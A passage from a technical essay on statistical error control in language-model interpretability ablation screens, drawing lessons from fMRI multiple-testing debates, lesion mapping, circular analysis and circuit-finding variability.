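### What an ablation version would need

This problem remains when the model's own output replaces the human label. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) explains that a network's output is a deterministic function of its inputs, so the null hypothesis of independence is always false. The point null is similarly false for nearly every active latent.

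An ablation version could keep the knockoff+ threshold and replace the regression coefficients with ablation effects. For each latent $j$, the researcher ablates both the latent and one matched control on the same prompts, then computes

$$W_j = |\hat\mu_j| - |\hat\mu_{c(j)}|,$$

where $c(j)$ is the control. In the running example, this takes about 16.4 million runs, twice as many as the screen alone. For the error rate to be valid, three conditions have to hold.

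- The null hypothesis has to be relative. It states that the latent's effect has the same distribution as its control's, so a discovery means that the latent matters more than a comparable perturbation.
- An irrelevant latent and its control have to be exchangeable. If the latent's edits are usually larger, irrelevant latents will win more than half of the comparisons, and the negative side will underestimate the false discoveries.
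- The signs of the null $W$s have to be independent. Twenty irrelevant latents with nearly the same direction would tend to win or lose together, so the researcher should ablate them as one cluster with one control.

Burns and colleagues developed a similar method for parts of a model's input, such as regions of an image or words in a text. They replace one part with a plausible alternative drawn from a model of that part given the rest of the input, measure how much the output changes, and apply the knockoff+ threshold to the changes. If the original part is no more influential than a random alternative, the change is equally likely to be positive or negative. Their proof requires the changes to be independent, but in simulations the method also controlled the FDR in some cases where the changes were dependent.

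To apply the same idea to latents, a researcher would redraw each latent's strength from its distribution given the other latents on that token. This would require a realistic model of sparse, non-negative activations, which the Gaussian knockoffs do not provide. Matched controls avoid the need for such a model, but the result then depends on how good the match is. A literature search found no published study that had built either version for a network's internal latents.

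## Brain imaging and the testing of many voxels

Neuroscientists have run tens of thousands of tests per study since the 1990s, and they have argued over most of the choices that researchers face in an ablation screen. Their main instrument is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygenation that accompany neural activity. It divides the brain into voxels, small volumes typically about 3 mm across. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* (Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard analysis.

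1. A volunteer lies in the scanner and alternates between two conditions, such as hearing grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.
2. Software corrects the images for head movement, aligns them with a standard brain and blurs them.
3. For each voxel separately, a regression measures how closely the signal follows the timing of the conditions.
4. A test across volunteers turns these measurements into one p-value per voxel.

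At this resolution, a whole-brain analysis takes about 50,000 tests, which are far from independent. With a blur 6 mm wide, more than 90 per cent of a voxel's signal comes from the voxels around it. Blurring reduces noise and makes up for differences between people's brains, but it also makes false positives cluster in patches that look like active regions.

### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues applied this analysis to a dead salmon and reported the result on a 2009 poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations, asked it to judge what each person was feeling, and compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. They counted a voxel as active if its uncorrected p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels.

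Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with BH and with an FWER correction. No voxels remained active under either correction, even at a level of 0.25.

By chance alone, about 8 of 8,064 voxels would have p-values below 0.001, and 16 is unsurprising because the voxels are correlated. The p-values may also have been too small because, according to the 2010 paper, the analysis did not account for correlation between successive scans. Correlation between tokens in one prompt can cause the same problem. Correcting for multiple tests fixes neither this problem nor circular analysis, which had inflated published correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

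The fish result showed the problem with leaving out proper correction, a common practice, though one fish can't show how many published findings were false. Bennett and colleagues checked five journals for 2008 and found that 143 of 490 studies (29 per cent) had used no proper correction. They also noticed that some researchers chose which comparisons to correct depending on the results.

Later surveys differed widely on the share of studies that used no correction. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) lists three of these surveys. The share was 41 per cent in a sample of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, but 19 and 6 per cent in two samples from 2010 and 2011. Those two samples covered only leading journals, which mostly explains the drop from 41 to 6 per cent. Yeung's own count for 2017 was 17 of 388 studies, or 4 per cent.

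In 2009 Lieberman and Cunningham defended leaving out the correction for multiple comparisons, arguing that strict thresholds miss real effects. They proposed p < 0.005 with a minimum of ten adjacent voxels as a compromise, and *Filtering and storage working memory networks in younger and older age* still cites the proposal in defence of an uncorrected threshold. Lieberman and Cunningham were right about the missed effects, but their compromise has no known error rate. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which it produced false clusters in pure noise almost every time.

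Its error rate also depends on voxel size and blur, which vary from study to study. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* found 152 papers that used the proposal to justify a threshold. Only 30 adopted the recommended values, and none of the 30 had both the voxel size and the blur of the original simulation.

Researchers worried about missed effects can control the FDR instead of the stricter FWER. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* reports that doing so gave substantially more power. Ablation researchers can also collect more data, since running another 500 prompts costs far less than scanning another 500 volunteers.

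### How cluster-size tests failed

Most fMRI studies test clusters instead of single voxels. The researcher keeps every voxel whose uncorrected p-value is below a cluster-forming threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001, and joins adjacent ones into clusters. A cluster is significant if noise alone would produce one at least that large in fewer than 5 per cent of studies. The test requires the null distribution of cluster sizes, which the software usually derived from random field theory, a mathematical description of smooth noise.

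Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, checked this distribution against real scans. They took public scans of 396 healthy people resting without a task, and analysed the scans as though the people had followed a schedule of activity and rest. In one design they drew 20 people at random, split them into two groups of ten and tested for a difference. No real difference existed, so every significant cluster was a false positive. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings in the three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, and counted the analyses with at least one false positive. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extends the total to 3 million analyses.

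| Test, with the FWER set to 5% | Null analyses with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, random field theory or similar | Usually 5% or less |
| Clusters, forming threshold 0.001 | Almost always above 5%, and highest in AFNI |
| Clusters, forming threshold 0.01 | Up to 60% |
| Permutation test, two groups | About 5% |
| Permutation test, one group | About 5% in only 60% of the settings |

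Eklund and colleagues also tried the informal rule of accepting any cluster of at least ten voxels, each with p < 0.001. With nearly every tool, this rule gave a false cluster in 50 to 90 per cent of analyses.

The theory fails because real scans violate its assumptions about noise. It assumes that the correlation between two voxels falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve. The curve that Eklund and colleagues plotted for comparison drops to 0.14 at 10 mm and to 0.0003 at 20 mm, but the measured correlation had a much longer tail. As a result, large clusters formed by chance more often than the theory predicts. The problem is worst at lenient forming thresholds because they produce larger clusters. The theory also assumes that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain, but false clusters were concentrated in the smoothest parts. In addition, AFNI had a 15-year-old bug that made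 its p-values too small.

The permutation test makes neither assumption. It is the maximum-statistic test described earlier, with cluster size in place of the t statistic. The researcher shuffles the group labels, records the size of the largest cluster, and repeats this thousands of times. Shuffling the labels leaves the images unchanged, so the null distribution reflects their long-range correlations and uneven smoothness. In one real task dataset, a cluster with a p-value of 0.018 under random field theory had a p-value of 0.249 under permutation.

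With only one group there are no labels to shuffle, so the permutation test flips signs instead. Sign flipping assumes that errors are symmetric, and the test sometimes failed when they were not. The sign-flip test for ablation effects has the same weakness.

### The replies to *Cluster failure*

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended random field theory. They argued that its formula for cluster size is an approximation that holds only at high thresholds, so its failure at 0.01 was expected, and that 0.001 is usually strict enough. They reran one of the two-group analyses at 0.001 and got acceptable error rates. They also objected that Eklund and colleagues had imposed the same pretend schedule on every person. Any signal change that everybody shares, such as one that occurs while the scanner settles, could line up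 with that schedule and produce a real effect in supposedly null data.

Their rerun also used 3 mm voxels instead of the original 2 mm. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) resampled 47 resting scans to smaller and smaller voxels. This adds no information, but the corrected p-values fell systematically, on average to less than half their original size. A researcher could therefore keep resampling until a cluster became significant. Such choices are common in brain imaging, and when 70 teams later analysed the same set of scans, they reached different conclusions.

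In *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), the original team answered the objection about the schedule by giving each person a different random one, but the false-positive rates did not fall. In scans from one site, however, activity near a large vein often correlated with the pretend task. This shared signal explained the failures of the one-group permutation test. After the team cleaned the data and made the test two-sided, its error rate fell to 5 per cent, although one site needed a cleaning procedure trained on its own scans. The same cleaning did not fix the cluster test based on random field theory.

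Stricter significance levels reduced that test's false positives much less than they should have. False positives should be a fifth as common at the 1 per cent level as at the 5 per cent level, but they were 0.69 times as common. At that ratio, a test with an actual false positive rate of 20 per cent at the 5 per cent level would have a rate of about 14 per cent at the 1 per cent level. A large ablation screen is more exposed to this problem because its cutoffs lie much further out in the tail.

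Null data can also make a method look better than it is. The error rate of FLAME1, an option in FSL, often stayed below 5 per cent in the resting scans because FLAME1 overestimates the variance between people when there is none. In null comparisons built from real task data, where people do differ, its error rate matched that of FSL's ordinary method.

How much of the literature was affected? The 2016 paper seemed to cast doubt on 40,000 studies, and its authors published a correction. NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), from Nichols's blog, gives a rough calculation instead. It multiplies the 40,000 by the shares that contain data, correct for multiple tests, test clusters and use a forming threshold of 0.01 or higher:

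$$40{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.59 \times 0.79 \times 0.24 \approx 3{,}600.$$

By the same estimate, about 13,000 studies had used no correction. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst setting. Not all of these findings are false, since a strong effect would survive a better test. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016) compared the old corrections with a permutation-based FDR and reached encouraging conclusions about the roughly 8,500 reports that used the stricter threshold.

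Practice changed slowly. Of 270 cluster-based studies from 2017 in Yeung's survey, 53 per cent either used a threshold more lenient than 0.001 or did not report one. Software defaults seem to explain much of this. SPM's default is 0.001, and 71 per cent of its users met that standard, compared with 23 per cent of users of FSL, whose default was 0.01. Defaults in interpretability libraries will probably have the same influence, so a poor one, such as the distance threshold in *reward-lens*, matters.

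### A resting-state test for ablation screens

Researchers can build null data from ablation effects they have already stored. In the running example, they would randomly split the 500 prompts into two halves and test, for every latent, whether its average effect differs between the halves. Any difference is due to chance, so with the FWER set to 5 per cent, the whole procedure, including the correction, should report at least one discovery in at most about 5 per cent of random splits. Repeating the split and tests 1,000 times requires no further runs of the network.

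This check can miss the same problem as the two-group scans, because skew in the effects largely cancels when two halves are compared but not in the one-group test that a screen uses. A harder check measures the effects of 100 latents on 50,000 prompts each, which takes 5 million runs. Subtracting each latent's average effect makes its true mean over this pool exactly zero but keeps the skew and the rare large effects. The researcher then repeatedly draws 500 prompts, runs the one-group test and counts how often it rejects. If it rejects 12 per cent of the time at the 0.05 level, its p-values need fixing before any correction for multiple testing can be trusted.

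### Voxels or regions as discoveries

Genovese, Lazar and Nichols brought BH to brain imaging in 2002, treating each voxel as a separate test. In *Topological FDR for neuroimaging* (2010), Chumbley, Worsley and colleagues object that voxel-wise FDR is the wrong quantity to control. Brain signals are continuous, and blurring spreads them further, so strictly speaking every voxel contains some signal. Every discovery is then true, and the FDR is zero whatever the researcher does. Testing whether an ablation effect is exactly zero has the same problem.

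Readers of an fMRI paper care about regions, but BH controls the false discovery rate among voxels. Suppose it declares 1,000 voxels active, of which 950 form one real region and 50 form five false patches elsewhere. The proportion of false discoveries is then 5 per cent among voxels but 83 per cent (five of six) among regions.

Chumbley and colleagues therefore count peaks, the local maxima of the statistical map. They take every peak above a preliminary height $u$ and ask how likely a peak that high is to reach the observed height $z$:

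$$p_u(z) = P(Z > z \mid Z > u) \approx \frac{\mathrm{EC}(z)}{\mathrm{EC}(u)}.$$

$\mathrm{EC}(z)$ is approximately the expected number of noise peaks above $z$ per unit of volume. For smooth Gaussian noise in three dimensions, it is proportional to $(z^2-1)e^{-z^2/2}$. With $u = 3$, a peak of height 4 has a p-value of 0.057 and a peak of height 5 has a p-value of 0.001. An ordinary voxel at height 4 would have a p-value of 0.00003, but a peak is the highest point in its neighbourhood, so it must be compared with other peaks. BH then runs on the peaks' p-values.

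In scans of one person watching moving dots, 27 peaks passed FWER control of peaks, 96 passed voxelwise BH, and the number passing BH on peaks was in between. Simulations suggest that many of the extra voxelwise findings were misplaced. In the simulations, 95 per cent of discoveries under FWER control were within one blur width of a true peak. BH on peaks was practically as accurate and usually found more peaks. Voxelwise BH found the most but was substantially less accurate.

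Latents that split one concept between them are like the 950 voxels of one region, and ablating them as one cluster is like counting regions instead of voxels. Tests on clusters still need a minimum effect size, because with enough data they can detect real but tiny effects, whether from a small bump in the brain signal or a cluster of nearly useless latents.

### Most of the brain responds

In 2012, Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues, in the project *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics*, averaged far more scans per person than usual and found that most of the brain responded in time with a simple task. The familiar maps with only a few active patches had therefore reflected the noise in the data as well as how the brain works.

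*Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks*, a follow-up from 2023, looked for a signal that repeated once a minute, in time with the task. Nearly all regions, including white matter, had one during every task. The study also examined selected regions at rest and found no such signal, so it is less likely to be an artefact that would appear in any scan with enough averaging. The traditional regions still responded most strongly, for example the occipital lobe in visual tasks.

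So the strength of the responses still distinguished regions after significance no longer did. Similarly, in an ablation screen, a finding such as "312 latents are causally relevant" depends on the number of prompts as well as on the network. A researcher could instead report how many latents have effects reliably above 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. With more prompts, these counts settle towards fixed values, while the number of latents with effects detectably different from zero keeps growing.

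### Lesion-symptom mapping

Functional MRI measures activity that accompanies a task, so it can't show that a region is necessary for that task. Brain damage can, so studying stroke patients is the closest analogue of ablation. In voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, researchers compare patients with and without damage at each voxel. According to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, this is currently the most popular lesion-mapping method.

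Researchers usually begin by excluding voxels that are damaged in only a few patients. *Lesion Topography Impact on Shoulder Abduction and Finger Extension*, for example, required damage in at least 10 patients. This serves the same purpose as requiring a latent to fire on a minimum number of prompts, and it also leaves fewer tests to correct for. To correct for the remaining tests, that study used a permutation threshold, while *Spatial normalization for voxel-based lesion symptom mapping* used FDR control, which it describes as a common choice.

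*Rapid auditory and phonemic processing relies on the left planum temporale* used a less strict form of family-wise error rate (FWER) control, called continuous FWER control. It records the $v$-th largest statistic from each permutation instead of the maximum, so it limits the chance of $v$ or more false positives rather than of even one. The study set $v$ to 32 voxels.

The method would suit an ablation screen. In the earlier example with 200 real effects among 16,384 latents, Bonferroni's cutoff for p was 0.000003. Setting $v = 10$ raises the cutoff to about 0.00033 if the tests are independent, because a screen at that cutoff averages 5.4 false positives and produces ten or more only 5 per cent of the time. The screen then finds about 43 real effects instead of 6, along with about 5 false ones. BH at 0.1 did almost as well, but continuous FWER control limits the number of false discoveries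 in the one study the researcher runs, and permutations extend that guarantee to correlated tests.

*Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) traces the main problem of lesion mapping to the pattern of the damage, which no correction for multiple testing solves. Strokes follow blood vessels, so certain voxels tend to be lost together, and the test can identify a voxel whose loss did not cause the deficit. In an invented example with 110 patients, damage to region A or region C causes the deficit, while region B plays no part in it but shares blood vessels with both.

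| Damaged regions | Patients | Patients with the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 20 |
| C and B | 20 | 20 |
| B only | 10 | 0 |
| None | 60 | 0 |

Of the 50 patients with damage to B, 40 have the deficit, compared with none of the other 60, which gives a correlation of 0.83. All 20 patients with damage to A have the deficit, but so do 20 of the other 90, which gives a correlation of 0.62. The deficit therefore correlates more strongly with B, the irrelevant region, than with A, and adding more patients of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more statistically significant. A model that considers all three regions together correctly identifies B as irrelevant, because the ten patients with damage only to B have no deficit.

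Mah and colleagues recommend such multivariate models for this reason. Replying to critics in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, Nachev (2014) stresses that the models are needed mainly because of how lesions are distributed, not because of how the brain distributes its functions. According to Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, ignoring that several areas share a function blurs the map but leaves it broadly faithful, whereas ignoring correlated damage has radically different consequences.

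A lesion analysis can still miss a relevant region when a function depends on several regions. *How distributed processing produces false negatives in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses* examines these false negatives, which can occur even with very large samples. In the example, 20 of the 90 patients with an intact region A have the deficit anyway because they lost region C, which weakens the evidence for A. If ten regions were critical instead of two, the evidence for each would be weaker still.

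Ablation avoids most of this bias because the researcher decides what to remove and compares the result with the intact network on the same prompt. Removing A and B separately would reveal A's full effect and show that B has none. The bias returns when researchers choose latents by association across prompts, since latents that fire together are like voxels that share a blood vessel. A latent for "the keys" could therefore predict failure in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study without causing it. The bias can also return when a researcher ablates a whole attention head or layer and attributes the effect to one of the signals that the head or layer carries.

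### Where networks differ from brains

Researchers can routinely ablate several of a network's features jointly, restore them one at a time, and rerun the same prompt with nothing else changed, whereas a neuroscientist can't repeat a stroke in the same patient with one region spared. They can also scramble a network's connections, which can't be done to a volunteer before a scan. And they can construct data in which the null hypothesis holds exactly, which avoids the debate in brain imaging over whether resting scans are truly null.

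Some brain imaging tools have no direct counterpart in feature ablation. Latents 5,000 and 5,001 are not neighbours in any meaningful sense, so blurring, random field theory and cluster-size tests don't apply. Grouping latents by direction or by how often they fire together could define neighbours, but a wider dictionary would split the same concept into more latents and so produce larger clusters, much as finer resampling produced smaller p-values in Mueller and colleagues' scans. Permutation tests transfer more easily because they don't require defining which features are neighbours.

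Brain imaging also has two advantages that ablation studies usually lack. A group study samples many people, so its p-values support claims about people in general, while most ablation studies sample prompts and run them on a single network. Neuroscientists can align every brain with a standard template and compare the same place across people. Dictionaries have no such template, and Li found that even the best-matched latents from separately trained dictionaries often differ in their ablation effects.

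## Selecting and testing on the same data, and the freedom of the analyst

Circular analysis means choosing what to test and testing it on the same data. For example, a researcher might rank 16,384 latents by ablation effect on a set of prompts, then report the top latent's effect on those same prompts. This exaggerates effects, and can do so even when the correction for multiple tests is sound.

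### How selection inflates an effect

Suppose again that no latent in the running example matters. Each average effect is then noise with a standard error of 0.0045. If the tests are independent, the largest of the 16,384 estimates typically lies about 4.1 standard errors from zero, which is an effect of 0.018 and an uncorrected p-value of 0.00004. On the prompts used to select it, this latent looks more important than the one with an effect of −0.012, but its expected effect on 500 new prompts is zero.

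Selection also inflates estimates of real effects. In the earlier screen with 200 relevant latents, each true effect was about 2.8 standard errors, but BH at 0.1 accepted only estimates beyond about 3.6. The 40 relevant latents that passed were mostly ones whose estimates were too high by chance, so their estimates average about 4.2 standard errors, roughly 50% above the true effect. BH still controlled the false discovery rate, since only about 4 of the 44 discoveries are false. With 2,000 prompts instead of 500, nearly all 200 would pass and the inflation would almost vanish.

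A researcher can also select prompts instead of latents. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study that finds no overall change in a population of neurons, splits the neurons by their baseline activity, and then finds a significant difference between the groups. The equivalent in an ablation study is to separate the prompts a latent helps from those it hurts. If a latent's effects are normal around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, the roughly 250 positive effects average +0.08, about 21 standard errors from zero. Each effect is real for its own prompt, but the split doesn't predict the latent's effect on a new prompt.

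### The dispute in brain imaging

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from correlations that looked too good. Some studies had reported correlations above 0.8 between a person's brain activity and a personality score. Measurement noise limits how high such a correlation can be:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}.$$

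With reliabilities of about 0.8 for the questionnaires and 0.7 for the scans, even a perfect relationship should give only about 0.75.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had correlated activity in every voxel with the personality score, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. In a simulation with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, this procedure produced correlations of about 0.8.

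Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) that a whole-brain regression is a valid single-step test and that the published correlations only described what the test had found. *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (Nichols and Poline, 2009) called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods of inference.

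Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”*, accepted that a properly corrected whole-brain test is valid. They pointed out that none of the critics disputed that the correlations were inflated, and that researchers had treated them as effect sizes. For example, one paper had compared the 74 per cent of variance that brain activity supposedly explained with 16 per cent for a questionnaire. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74 in the surveyed literature, 66 came from circular analyses. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which the correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, and the variance explained from 66 to 31 per cent.

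The two sides were largely defending different claims. The critics were right that a corrected test can establish that a correlation exists, but it doesn't make the reported size of the correlation in the selected voxels believable. Similarly, BH can justify a list of latents from an ablation screen, but the effect sizes reported for them are too large.

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed that the problem went well beyond correlations with personality. Of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The main claims of those 57 papers may still hold, because they may not depend on the affected result and the distortion may be small.

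This bias can also be very large, and a held-out test set does not prevent it if the test data were also used to select the features. In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues tried to decode from brain activity which of two judgements volunteers were making about pictures of objects. They first used all the scans to select voxels that differed between conditions, and only then divided the scans into a training half and a test half. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent, and it was just as high when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy for the judgement fell to chance. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75 per cent but remained significant.

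### Testing on fresh prompts

The simplest remedy is to select latents on one set of prompts and test them on another. This works with any selection rule, including a researcher's hunch. All prompts from one template or article should go into the same set, or the test set will repeat some of the noise that guided the selection. A researcher who swaps the two sets, as in cross-validation, has to redo the selection each time.

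Splitting the data between selection and testing leaves a neuroscientist with half the scans for each. The loss is much smaller in a language model study, where more prompts are usually available, and splitting can reduce the computation needed for the whole screen. For example, a researcher can rank all the latents using a gradient estimate on 500 prompts, then ablate only the top 500 latents on fresh prompts.

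| | Ablate every latent | Screen, then ablate 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to correct for | 16,384 | 500 |
| p-value needed for a lone discovery, BH at 0.1 | 0.000006 | 0.0002 |
| Prompts for 80 per cent power, effect of 0.012 | 2,000 | 1,450 |
| Ablated runs | 33 million | 725,000 |

The correction needs to cover only 500 tests because the fresh prompts were not used to choose them. The procedure misses relevant latents that the gradient ranks too low, so its list of discoveries may be incomplete.

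The same design would fail if the ablation tests reused the screening prompts. Suppose no latent matters and the gradient predicts every ablation effect perfectly. The top 500 of the 16,384 latents would then all have p-values below about 0.03. BH at 0.1, applied to those 500 tests, accepts the entire list whenever the largest p-value is below 0.1, so it would falsely declare all 500 latents relevant.

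### Filters that leave the error rate intact

A filter can safely use the same prompts as the test if, for an irrelevant latent, passing the filter is independent of the test statistic. The latent's p-value then has the same distribution after filtering as before, and the researcher can correct for only the latents that remain.

A minimum number of firing prompts, counted in the clean runs, usually satisfies this condition. A less obvious safe filter uses the ablation effects themselves. If a latent's 500 effects are treated as a vector, the t statistic depends only on the vector's direction, and the sum of squared effects depends only on its length. Direction and length are independent if the effects are independent and normal around zero. The researcher can therefore run an ordinary t-test after discarding latents with a small sum of squares, but not after discarding those with a small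 average.

This argument fails for a minimum-effect null, because if the true average equals the margin rather than zero, a large sum of squares makes a large average more likely.

Filters that merely look unrelated to the test can cause trouble. Say a researcher measures how much each ablation hurts 100 task prompts ($\bar T$) and 400 other prompts ($\bar C$). The researcher selects latents with a large total, $\bar T + \bar C$, and tests whether the harm is specific to the task, $\bar T - \bar C$. If each prompt's effect has variance $\sigma^2$,

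$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar T + \bar C,\; \bar T - \bar C) = \frac{\sigma^2}{100} - \frac{\sigma^2}{400} > 0.$$

The task average is noisier, so a large total is more often due to luck on the task prompts. An irrelevant latent whose total is 3 standard errors above zero shows, on average, a difference of 1.8 standard errors, which looks like specificity. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn about this kind of imbalance.

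Pooling the prompts removes the bias. The average over all 500 is $(100\,\bar T + 400\,\bar C)/500$, and its covariance with the difference is $(\sigma^2 - \sigma^2)/500 = 0$. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) gives simulations and a formal treatment of a similar pooled average, used to choose which part of a brain recording to analyse. With ablation effects, pooling also requires the two kinds of prompt to have similar variances.

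### Correcting for selection without splitting

A behaviour that appears on only 45 prompts leaves little to split. The researcher can then build the selection into the test. If a latent enters the analysis only when its z-value exceeds a cutoff $c$ in size, the relevant probability is conditional on having passed:

$$p_{\text{selected}} = \frac{P(|Z| \ge |z|)}{P(|Z| \ge c)}.$$

With a cutoff of 2.16, which about 500 of 16,384 null latents would pass, the p-value of the latent in the running example rises from 0.007 to 0.24. The calculation requires an explicit selection rule, so it doesn't work when a researcher looks at a plot and picks what seems interesting.

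Another option is to widen the confidence intervals so that they remain valid whichever latent the researcher singles out. Intervals of ±4.7 standard errors cover all 16,384 true effects at once with at least 95 per cent probability. The top latent in the all-null screen would have an interval of 0.018 ± 0.021, which includes zero. The maximum-statistic test also gives a valid p-value for the top latent, but the latent's estimated effect remains inflated.

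In 2009 Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote that their field had yet to develop methods for modelling the effect of selection, and suggested simulation. If the data can't be split and the selection can't be modelled, their last resort is to label the biased results as circular.

### Choices that a p-value does not reflect

Fresh prompts protect against only one kind of selection. The researcher also chooses an output measure, a population of prompts, a replacement value, a threshold and a dictionary, and the p-value is calculated as if these choices had been fixed in advance. If a researcher tests six combinations at the 5 per cent level and reports the best, the false-positive rate is between 5 per cent (if the six always agree) and 26 per cent (if they are independent).

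Analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data without being dishonest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues in which 70 teams used one set of brain scans to answer the same research questions and reached different conclusions. A reader who saw only one team's p-values would have had no sign of the disagreement.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a comparable experiment without the teams. Mahale searched for the circuit behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 small under every combination of settings on a grid of seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the altered prompts that supply replacement values, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed that samples the prompts. All the options came from published implementations. Fixed code then turned each circuit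 into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as that the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers.

Of 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to statement $c$, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

| What the two analyses have in common | Pairs that disagree |
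|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed for sampling prompts | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the statement | 27.1% |

The most common conclusion, reached in 41 per cent of analyses, was that the behaviour is located in early layers and spread over many components. The second most common, reached in 28 per cent, was that it is located in late layers and in few components. Variation from resampling the prompts explains almost none of this disagreement, yet it is the only variation that an ordinary p-value measures.

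The headline figure of 73 per cent is too harsh, because the grid compares circuits of ten connections with circuits of ten thousand, which will naturally be described differently. I put more weight on the 27 per cent for the layers alone, though even that average includes the two largest sizes, at which every analysis agreed. The grid also counts every combination equally, including ones that few researchers would choose, and one metric is heavily overrepresented among the surviving analyses. When circuit size was fixed, disagreement was less common for real circuits than for random ones (27 against 42 per cent), so the searches had found something that random circuits lack.

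Méloux and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a Llama model that had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. The same gradient method, with different ways of averaging scores and replacing activations, produced one circuit with 28 connections and another with 10. The two shared only 3 connections. Their predictions differed from the full model's on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts, so neither is clearly better by this measure. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets have an average overlap above 0.8, well above the 0.56 in their own experiments.

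Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits often don't mean different explanations. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a repeated sequence, using tokens from different frequency ranges. Even circuits from the same range overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.80 on average, depending on the model. But connections found in only one range's circuit improved performance on the other ranges 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. They conclude that each search finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

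Mahale tested this reading and found that two circuits agreed, right or wrong, on 60 per cent of prompts. Circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would have agreed almost as often. The two circuits did not fail on the same prompts, as they should have if they were interchangeable.

The two results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the inputs while holding the method fixed, and compared overall accuracy. Mahale also varied the method, and compared individual prompts. Two circuits can each be right 90 per cent of the time on every kind of input and still fail on different examples. So two circuits with similar accuracy may not be the same mechanism, and low overlap between them doesn't refute either one. Neither study covers single latents, where exact ablation removes the search step and therefore some of the analyst's freedom.

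### The dictionary as a sampled object

The dictionary also comes from a single training run, and Li's experiment on two image models shows how much that matters. The table counts the ablations that carried over to a latent's closest match in another dictionary.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs that carried, of 512 | 54 | 230 | 356 |
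| Shuffled pairs that carried, of 1,536 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latents that carried to all four other dictionaries, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. However, only 8 per cent of latents in the first setting and 58 per cent in the last had nearly the same ablation effect in all five dictionaries.

Li also tried replacing the single partner with a weighted combination of latents from the other dictionary, in case the missing latents had split into several. This turned few of the failures into successes. In the first setting, the number of successful pairs rose from 304 to 345 of 2,560.

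Similar directions are not enough either, because the partner may fire on different parts of the image. A better check compares what the two latents add to the activations at their own layer. If $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their firing patterns, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the relative squared error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

With equal strengths and both cosines at 0.95, the error is 0.195, which is below Li's limit of 0.25. With both cosines at 0.90, the error is 0.38, so the pair fails. This check requires no ablated runs, and it mispredicted the result of the full ablation test for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs per setting. One pair that passed the check but failed the ablation test did so again on a new set of images.

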